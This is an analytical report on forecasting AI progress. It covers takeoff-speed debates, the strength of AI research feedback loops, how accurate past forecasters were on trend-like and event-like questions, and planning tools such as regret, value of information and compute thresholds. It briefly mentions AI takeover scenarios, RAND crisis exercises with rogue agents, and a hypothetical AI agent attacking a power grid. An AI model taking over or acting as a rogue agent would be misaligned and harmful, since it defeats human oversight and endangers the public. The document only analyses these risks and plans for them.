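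Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test of the argument about jumps in 2018. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At 3% growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even his "slow" takeoff would be faster than any past economic growth, but people would have warning. Yudkowsky thought AI could become powerful enough to take over while economic statistics still looked ordinary, because regulation and habit would keep it out of most industries until then.

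If Yudkowsky is right, this test would show it too late for anyone to use the answer. When he and Christiano debated in 2021, they looked for a question that would resolve sooner and found one: whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score.

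The result favored Yudkowsky's view by a factor of at least two (16 ÷ 8). Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should have raised their probability for Yudkowsky's to about 67%. This modest change took four years and came from a single question that both men had expected to resolve "no".

A smooth takeoff can also be fast. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Christiano said in November 2026 that progress was on course to become very rapid very soon, and that an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months.

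### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be. Better algorithms raise AI's capabilities, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. In their model,

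loop strength = return to research × extra effort per index point × index points from better algorithms

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if the supply of researchers and chips stops growing. If it is below 1, each round of the feedback loop adds less than the last, and progress slows unless people keep adding resources.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The loop then sustains itself if one more index point raises research effort by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

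The best available estimate is lower. Anthropic's engineers said in a company survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 and got 9% per point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.6.

That estimate could be too high or too low. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers in another survey reported gains of only 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would be 2% to 4% per point. But an average can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points instead of 16, the figure would be 17%, above the threshold. The paper concludes that the loop is probably getting stronger. Two of its coauthors write in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

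A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. At a strength of 0.6, an extra 1% of progress leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If the strength stayed at 0.6, progress would eventually run at 2.5 times the speed it would have without feedback.

The companies' own figures are rising fast, but most measure how much researchers use AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Neither figure shows that better algorithms are arriving faster. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is a more direct measure. In it, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026,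 up from 50% for models released in 2025.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that AI models are already improving at an accelerating rate. Marcus replies in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that the company has shown only faster coding under human control, and that AGI will need new ideas. He is right that lines of code are a poor measure of scientific progress, but the comparison of research decisions is harder to dismiss as just faster coding.

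Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, that would mean each index point now adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, so the 16 points together would have made researchers 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. The two models differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of the disagreement may be about whether AI has made researchers one and a half times or four times as productive.

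According to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Anthropic acknowledged in November that its pace might have doubled since 2024 and 2025. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a report on Anthropic in which METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this result because METR relied on unpublished data and Anthropic's internal index.

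Even if both figures are right, they don't show that the loop's strength has passed 1. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. A steady loop with a strength of 0.4 would eventually produce the same speedup. But a weak loop's effect takes time to build up, so a speedup this large so soon would suggest a stronger loop.

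The loop could also run into a part of the work that AI can't improve. Suppose half the computation in a training run goes to a process that AI can optimise and half to one that it can't. Even if AI reduced the first half to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect bottlenecks like this to produce growth spurts that fade unless AI learns to improve the other half.

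Progress might also be fast only in fields where AI's work is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, mainly in software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Reed (2026) goes further, arguing in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research wouldn't be enough to produce superintelligence across all fields.

### What to expect by the end of 2028

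The three positions make different predictions for the Capabilities Index, whose record was 174 in early November 2026.

| Position | Index in November 2028 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 196 to 202 | The record stays above Epoch's range for a year or more |
| Feedback bends the trend | About 230 if the pace doubles, more if it keeps rising | Researchers report large gains, but the index rises no faster |
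| A breakthrough is needed | No particular level | AI built with today's methods takes over most research or office work |

A forecaster who expects the trend to continue would add 28 points to either the trend line or the latest record, and the two results are the ends of the first range. Feedback should appear before 2028 as equal gains arriving at shorter intervals. If the acceleration is broad, this should happen in negotiation and teaching as well as in programming. Kokotajlo would rather measure how much AI speeds up programmers every six months, because he expects METR's tests to run out of long enough tasks.

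The breakthrough view is the hardest to test. LeCun and Marcus can accept that benchmark scores will rise a lot and still expect AI to keep failing in unfamiliar situations. If the missing idea has a 5% chance of arriving each year, there is a 90% chance that it won't arrive within two years, so its absence at the end of 2028 would be almost no evidence against the view.

### Weighting the three positions

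A forecaster can combine all three positions by weighting each position's forecast by the chance that the position is right. The same method combines the chances of a federal AI law with and without a major incident. The positions must be mutually exclusive. One way to make them so is to ask first whether today's methods are enough for transformative AI and, if they are, whether feedback changes the trend.

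Suppose the question is whether AI will be able to do all AI research without people by the end of 2028. A forecaster might give the steady trend a weight of 45%, with a 15% chance of such an AI by then; feedback a weight of 35%, with a 60% chance; and the need for a breakthrough a weight of 20%, with a 10% chance. The weighted average is about 30%. All six numbers are illustrative, and informed people would choose very different ones. thezvi puts the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 alone at slightly under 50%.

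The weights should change as evidence comes in. Suppose the index passes 195 by November 2027, a gain of 21 points in a year instead of 14. Suppose also that the forecaster had given this a 15% chance under the steady trend, 60% with feedback and 20% if a breakthrough is needed. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding chance and rescaling to total 100% gives new weights of 21%, 66% and 13%. The forecast for the end of 2028 rises from 30% to 44%, before the forecaster reconsiders the chances within each position.

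Averaging dates instead of probabilities would be a mistake. Medians of 2029, 2032 and 2060 average to 2040, a year that is not especially likely under any of the three positions.

The positions also affect one another. If feedback makes AI a much better researcher, AI could find the missing idea sooner. Kokotajlo expects new paradigms to follow soon after research accelerates. The chance of a breakthrough should therefore rise as AI does more research, as in Davidson's estimates that count trials by effort instead of by year.

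## How accurate forecasters have been on each kind of question

If this distinction is useful, forecasters should have done better on trend-like questions than on event-like ones. Nobody seems to have tested this by labelling questions in advance and comparing accuracy. But several groups have checked AI forecasts against outcomes, and we can sort their questions afterwards.

### Why rare events flatter a forecaster

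Most unusual events don't happen, so a forecaster can score very well on event-like questions while knowing little. Suppose 100 questions each concern an event with a 2% chance, and two of the events happen. Someone who says 2% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.0196, close to a perfect 0. On 100 harder questions, half the events happen, and another forecaster correctly sorts the questions into those with an 80% chance and those with a 20% chance. That forecaster scores 0.16, about eight times worse, despite knowing much more.

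A fairer measure is skill over a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error)

A skill of 0 means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, 1 means perfect, and a negative number means worse than the baseline. On the rare events, forecasting "no change" (0% every time) scores 0.02, so the first forecaster's skill is 0.02. On the harder questions, forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25, so the second forecaster's skill is 0.36. For a quantity, the error is the distance between the forecast and the result.

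### AI progress outran the forecasters

In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). A year later he reported that they had expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7% to about 13%, but it had reached about 50%. They missed by about 37 points, and a forecast of no change would have missed by about 43, so their skill was about 0.14. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI experts had underestimated progress by even more, and forecasters' predictions were again too low in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023.

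A larger test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October, they forecast 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

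| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results weren't independent, because better language models raised all of them. Underestimating that one development is closer to a single large mistake than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

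Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual figure of 0.01 million. One large plant could multiply such a small total many times over, even though the carbon removal question looks trend-like because its answer is a total. Counting decisions, the first of the seven sorting tests, would have pointed to this risk.

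Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. This may be partly because experts expected faster change in both AI and climate, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat a forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. The result is therefore good evidence that forecasters should work out these simple forecasts before departing from them, though only weak evidence that judgement is useless. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak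 evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but none that they beat the trend forecast.

### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern in 2025

The 421 people who forecast AI's progress in 2025 were much more bullish than most forecasters. AI Digest (2025) recruited them mainly through social media and its mailing list between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table shows their skill over "no change", calculated from the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The last column shows the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the result, which should be about 80% if they were well calibrated.

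| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Skill over "no change" | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 86% |
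| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.66 | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Negative | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, and 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the result. The overall median for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but only because it combined two groups with opposite errors. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high. Forecasting skill, measured from the scores available when each group answered, was about 0.2 for the first group and 0.4 for the second.

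The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. It still had considerable skill (calculated on a logarithmic scale, since revenue grows by multiplication), because a forecast of "no change" would have been too low by a factor of 6.5. Extending the existing trend would have been more accurate than either. AI Digest told respondents that OpenAI's monthly revenue times 12 had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, which is 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $18 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's figure had been $100 million in September 2023 and was on course for $1 billion by the end of 2024, which extends to another $6 billion. The total is about $24.5 billion, too low by a factor of 1.24.

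The revenue trend was fairly reliable, but the forecasters didn't follow it. Epoch AI found that many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's August revenue, which had probably grown by half by December. Anyone who multiplied that figure by a yearly growth rate missed four months of growth. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, did this. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question with a forecast of about $17 billion.

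Cotra forecast that the top score on Epoch's Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. It had already reached 174 by November, so her forecast was again too low. But she was off by five points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 20.

Public concern is harder to sort. Like GPU rents, it depends on many people, and the poll that measures it combines thousands of answers. But forecasters had little reason to expect a steady rise. The median forecast missed by 1.4 percentage points, while a forecast of "no change" would have missed by 0.2. Some forecasters expected job losses or safety worries to push concern up sharply, and that didn't happen.

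The survey's most event-like questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels, since one company makes that decision. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three levels rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Three questions are far too few to measure skill on events. The score also depends on a disputed resolution, because AI Digest originally expected the question on chemical, biological and nuclear risks to be unanswerable after OpenAI changed its risk categories. Without that question, the score would be 0.14.

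### The pace of the *AI 2027* scenario

AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its *AI 2027* scenario and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. If a quantity grows steadily at 65% of the predicted pace, the forecast is off by 35% of the predicted gain, while a forecast of no change is off by 65%. The forecast's error is therefore about 46% smaller than the error from assuming no change, which gives it a skill of about 0.46.

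The 65% figure is an average by category. AI Futures Project prefers this method because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which would otherwise dominate. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Computing power, the most trend-like quantity, was mostly on pace and raised the individual average, so the gap between the two averages is useful for testing the sort into trend-like and event-like questions.

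The scenario predicted that the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. For METR's task time horizon, the forecast's accuracy depends on which version is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

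AI Futures Project graded the predictions itself, and predictions from a single scenario are not independent. If the scenario overestimated the overall pace of AI progress, most of its numbers would be too high.

### Right trend, wrong protagonist

The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). Its overall score is 57%, counting each partial hit as half. For predictions published up to 2024, it scored 75% on industry, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment.

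These scores seem to support sorting questions into trend-like and event-like, since deals and government decisions are event-like. But there were only four predictions about investment, and turning one miss into a hit would raise that score from 38% to 63%. Including the 2025 predictions lowers the industry score to 68% and raises the geopolitics score to 43%. The topics also don't match the two kinds of question, since "industry" includes event-like predictions, such as whether a website would sell its users' posts to an AI company as training data.

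State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the wording and grade of every prediction, so they can be sorted again. By a strict reading, only eight are trend-like, meaning that they concern a total or share that results from many separate decisions, such as investment in humanoid robots or the share of new code projects using the JAX programming framework. Four of the eight were hits and four were misses, for a score of 50%, while the other 61 scored 58%. Someone else might classify a few differently, but these scores show no sign that the trend-like predictions did better.

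Hit rates are a poor test, however, because the writers chose what to predict. Two of the four trend-like misses contradicted the mechanical forecast. The writers expected investment in humanoid robots to tail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. They expected JAX's share to rise from 1% to 5%, but it stayed below 1%. One of the hits, that investors would put over $100 million into organisations working on AI alignment, looked like a prediction about a total, but Anthropic alone made it come true by raising up to $4 billion.

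Some grades were also generous. In 2021 the writers predicted that an image-recognition model with a tenth of the best model's parameters would match its performance. They graded this prediction correct because of a model that had about a fifth of the parameters and scored slightly lower than the best one.

The descriptions of the failed predictions are better evidence for separating trend-like from event-like questions than the percentages are. The State of AI Report says some of its predictions got the trend right but were wrong about who would drive it. In 2024, for example, it predicted that Apple's research would speed up the move towards AI that runs on people's own devices. The move happened, but Apple's research didn't drive it. Other predictions got the timing wrong. The 2023 report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, which was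 too early. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake by giving its leading company a much bigger lead than its real counterpart had.

### Time-series questions and market questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests AI systems against human forecasters, comes closest to comparing the two kinds of question directly. Some of its questions are generated from data series, such as chess players' ratings, and others are taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives examples of the market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The institute scores the data-series and market questions separately and gives the two sets equal weight.

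This is close to, but not the same as, the split between trends and events. One market question asks whether the United States will record 10,000 cases of bird flu, which is a threshold on a count. A question about one chess player's rating uses a data series, but the result depends on one person's games. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the questions resolved so far have short horizons and come from data series. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in finding limits to the benchmark, but this limit matters because success at predicting next month's value of a series doesn't establish that anyone can predict its value in three years.

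Comparing raw scores on the two types of question can mislead, because a forecaster can score well on rare events by always saying 0%. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a forecaster who says 50% to every question scores 50. *The copier line* gives the superforecasters' score on market questions as 75.6, after an adjustment for difficulty. On a set of questions where only 2% of the events happen, someone who always said 0% would score 86.

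For a heavily traded question, the market price is a much stronger baseline than "no change". *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. On 1,610 harder questions from an active prediction market, the system did slightly worse than the market price. But combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone, so the forecasts contained some information that the price didn't reflect. Judgement can therefore improve forecasts on event-like questions even when it is no more accurate than the market by itself.

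### Events forecast 25 years ahead

Forecasts about nuclear weapons are the best evidence against a simple rule that trends are predictable and events aren't. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts and well-informed generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasts also covered border changes over the same periods. Tetlock and colleagues chose outcomes that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years.

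This study's Brier score of 0.07 could have come from knowing the base rate. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that didn't. Knowing the base rate doesn't improve this score, and guessing gets 0.5. Experts scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while generalists' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On border changes, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

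The published averages also allow a rough calculation of skill. Three of the 23 places went nuclear: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Experts gave them average 25-year probabilities of 71% to 75%, and generalists gave 51% to 54%. If each group's average is treated as one forecast, the Brier scores are about 0.03 for experts and 0.055 for generalists, compared with 0.13 for a forecast of "no change". The experts' skill relative to "no change" was therefore nearly 0.8, even though each case depended on one government's decision.

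There are good reasons not to expect this for most AI events. The samples were small, the participants had little time, and many of the cases were easy, such as countries with no interest in nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, so the forecasters in 1997 only had to look a year ahead for those two. The experts also gave Iran a 52% chance of getting nuclear weapons, and nobody knows how close it came.

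Tetlock and colleagues adopt political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that some processes have more regular causes than others. A country needs certain technology, money and motives to build nuclear weapons, and an expert can check for them. Borders change for too many different reasons for an expert to do the same. Some AI events may resemble the nuclear cases. For example, only a few companies can afford a gigawatt-scale data center, so an expert could probably name most of the firms that will build one, even without knowing when each data center will open.

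### Agreement and accuracy

Forecasters disagree most about distant questions, where nobody can yet check their accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, experts rated the four AI results about 2.5 times as likely as superforecasters did. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. In the institute's later project with people chosen because they disagreed, the estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, a difference of about 170 times.

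*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much during four months of debate, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Near-term accuracy doesn't show which side to believe either. The correlations between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. This doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. Expert groups differed little in accuracy, only some of the questions were about AI, and someone good at extending trends may not be good at judging an unprecedented event.

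The 2025 survey had a similar result. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The results therefore hardly favor one date over another, though AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* takes the accurate benchmark forecasts as naive evidence that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the median date. The two groups may expect similar scores next year but disagree about what those scores mean.

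When forecasters share a mistake, their agreement isn't evidence that they are right. Experts and superforecasters both thought an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 was unlikely and expected hydrogen to become much cheaper, and they were wrong on both questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel that tracks forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts expect major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about their speed and scope. The institute had to correct its description of one question, which asked what share of the panel would later choose a given answer. That share isn't the probability that the answer is right. Someone could answer 60% because they are certain that 60% of panelists will call progress rapid, or because they think there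 is a 60% chance that all of them will. Researchers can measure disagreement on such a panel immediately, but they have to wait for forecasts to resolve before they can measure accuracy.

### How far the split holds

Past results suggest that sorting questions this way is more useful for choosing a forecasting method than for predicting how accurate a forecast will be. Extending a trend did at least as well as individual experts in the 2022 tournament, and it would have missed 2025 AI revenue by a factor of 1.24 instead of 1.9. The *AI 2027* predictions about computing power held up better than those about programming scores. The evidence on named companies and dated deals comes mostly from a few dozen self-graded predictions, which show what kind of mistake people make more clearly than how often they make it.

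Some of the worst misses on quantities were on questions that the sorting tests would have marked as doubtful. MATH was only a few months old when Steinhardt's forecasters predicted its scores, and FrontierMath was newer still, so neither had a record as long as the forecast horizon. The total for carbon removal depended on a few plants. But a failed test is easy to find once the answer is known, and failed tests don't explain every miss. AI revenue had a usable trend, yet the median forecast was wrong by nearly a factor of two after one year. Planners should consider an error of that size normal for a fast-growing quantity, even when the question is clearly trend-like.

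The nuclear forecasts show that labeling a question event-like can also lead forecasters to underestimate how predictable it is. Before giving up on predicting an event, a forecaster should ask whether it has a short list of preconditions that someone can check.

In a fair test, people would sort the questions before knowing the answers. The 2022 tournament still has 134 unresolved questions, and the next group resolves in 2030. Several people could label them independently now and record the "no change" and trend forecasts for each. If the sort works, extending the trend should beat "no change" by a wide margin on the questions they label trend-like, and by little or nothing on the rest.

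## Dividing research and strategy between trends and events

After sorting its questions, an organisation still has to divide its money between forecasting, plans tied to a projected date, and preparation for events whose timing it can't predict. The choice is difficult because a plan that fits a trend closely can do badly after a shock.

### Choosing between two plans

Suppose a government agency tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It could spend its whole budget on a large testing centre for the kind of model expected if the trend continues. Or it could hire a smaller team of generalists and keep some money in reserve. This second plan is robust, meaning that it does acceptably across many futures rather than best in the expected one. The shock might be a new type of AI that the testing centre can't handle. The values in the table are illustrative.

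| Plan | Value if the trend holds | Value after a shock | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend-based | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Robust | 7 | 6 | 3 |

If p is the chance of a shock, the trend-based plan has an expected value of 10 − 8p and the robust plan 7 − p. The robust plan therefore has the higher expected value only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%.

Regret is the gap between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future. The robust plan has a regret of 3 if the trend holds, and the trend-based plan has a regret of 4 after a shock. An agency that wants to minimise its largest regret would therefore choose the robust plan, without estimating the chance of a shock.

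Expected value suits decisions that an organisation makes often and can recover from, because good and bad luck tend to even out. Under the regret rule, the organisation would choose the robust plan even if a shock had only a 1% chance, giving up 2.9 points on average. That makes little sense for a routine purchase, but it may be reasonable for a one-off decision when nobody knows whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

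High stakes don't always require a different rule. If the trend-based plan were worth −50 after a shock instead of 2, expected value would favour the robust plan at any probability of a shock above about 5%. The regret rule also has an odd weakness, since a rejected proposal can change the choice between the other plans. Suppose someone proposes a third plan, worth 12 if the trend holds and 0 after a shock. The largest regrets become 4 for the trend-based plan, 5 for the robust plan and 6 for the new one. The agency would reject the new plan but switch from the robust plan to the trend-based one.

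### When more research is worth paying for

The value of information is how much better a decision will be, on average, if the decision-maker learns something first. If the agency puts the chance of a shock at 30%, it would choose the trend-based plan, worth 7.6 on average. If it could find out for certain whether a shock was coming, it would choose the better plan each time and average (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 6) = 8.8. Perfect information is worth the difference, 8.8 − 7.6 = 1.2, which is the most any study could be worth.

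A real study might raise the estimate to 60% or lower it to 10%. For these to average 30%, the higher result must have a 40% chance. If the estimate rose to 60%, the agency would switch to the robust plan and gain 1.2, so the study is worth 0.4 × 1.2, or about 0.5. A study that could only move the estimate to 20% or 40% would be worth nothing for this decision, since both are below 43%.

Trend-like questions are therefore rarely worth much research once forecasters have a reasonable range. Extending a trend line and checking it against other start dates takes a day or two, and a more exact growth rate seldom changes what anyone does. The time is better spent on what could break the trend, on thresholds close to the forecast, and on conditional questions. Sarma and colleagues note that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of an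 event whether a particular policy would change that chance. Two forecasts, one with the policy and one without it, would be more useful.

Sarma and colleagues also rate the evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. They consider trends in computing power and investment highly robust, and predictions of specific dates and economic effects weak. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent each kind of evidence is, not its past predictive accuracy, but they support the same division of effort. Sarma and colleagues add that a yearly review would be too slow if major advances could come in the late 2020s.

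### Planning for a projected date

Suppose the agency wants stronger computer security in place before any model scores 190 on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The record in November 2026 was 174. If it kept rising by 14 points a year, it would reach 190 around the end of 2027, or in early June of that year if the pace doubled. The new security takes six months to install, so the agency could wait until the middle of 2027 if it trusted the trend, but would have to start in December 2026 to be ready for the faster pace.

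Which date to plan for depends on the costs of being early and late. If each month of delay costs L and each month of unnecessary earliness costs E, the agency should be ready by the date at which

chance that a model has already reached 190 = E ÷ (E + L)

Leaving dangerous software exposed for a month is much worse than paying for guards and equipment a month early. If each month late is nine times as bad as each month early, the agency should choose the date by which there is a 10% chance that a model has reached 190. The forecast's median date would be right only if being late and being early were equally bad.

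The same trend can justify starting different policies at different times. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policies assume the shorter plausible timelines and respond when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, even before its release. They would support research and training continuously, since stopping and restarting is expensive. Governments can wait for evidence of job losses before helping workers, but they need years to set up retraining programmes and benefits that can expand quickly. Sarma and colleagues warn that this gradual approach could fail if AI displaced many workers at once.

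### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers also rely on trends when they regulate models by training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A fixed threshold is easy to check before a model exists, but it goes out of date in two opposite ways.

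As chips get cheaper, more developers can reach the threshold. If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $14 million in five years. The law would then cover many ordinary companies that lawmakers did not have in mind.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two years, and California's threshold would not cover that model. Raising the threshold makes this worse. If lawmakers raised it fivefold a year to keep up with the largest runs, after two years the threshold would be 225 times the compute needed to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model.

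A lawmaker who wants to cover only the largest developers should raise the training-compute threshold on a schedule. A lawmaker worried about a particular ability should use compute only to decide which models to test, and should lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, draw on public health and climate policy for principles about when to regulate and which levels of risk should trigger regulation. They expect AI to bring feedback loops and cascading failures, and a threshold based only on training compute would not account for either.

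### Preparing for events without a date

An agency can't know which AI emergency will come first, but many emergencies require a contact list, the legal power to act, and practice. Girven reports that a team at RAND, an American think tank, has run 52 two-hour exercises based on nine AI crises, including rogue agents and economic disruption. Participation totalled more than 1,400 hours, or about 13 or 14 players per exercise. The exercises are meant to show which decisions and powers officials would need, not to predict a crisis. They can reveal, for example, that nobody has the authority to shut down a data center, but they are weaker evidence of how people would behave under real pressure.

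Drafting legislation in advance is useful because a crisis can briefly make it possible to pass a law. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, and much of it came from existing proposals. Legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever text is available, which is a reason to write a careful AI bill before an emergency and for opponents to examine it before then too. Many crises lead to no law, so the draft may never be used.

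Governments can also arrange in advance how to talk to each other in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours, and the two governments agreed on a direct line the following year. The AI incident channel that the United States announced with China in 2026 could serve a similar purpose. If an AI agent from an American company attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials could ask whether the attack was deliberate before deciding how to respond. The channel can help even if neither country predicted the incident, but only if officials answer quickly and the other side believes them.

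### Commitments that depend on evidence

Some organisations promise in advance to act if they see certain evidence. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards, but it loosened that commitment in 2026. A company that sets its own conditions for acting can change them, and it is most tempted to do so when rivals are close behind and a pause would set it back the most.

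Researchers disagree about how binding such triggers should be. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that existing policies lack shared triggers and responses agreed in advance, which could leave organisations paralysed or improvising in a crisis. Sarma and colleagues also want clear triggers, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research, but they would use them to prompt a reassessment rather than an automatic response. They point out that AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy. People also argue about what a milestone means once a model reaches it.

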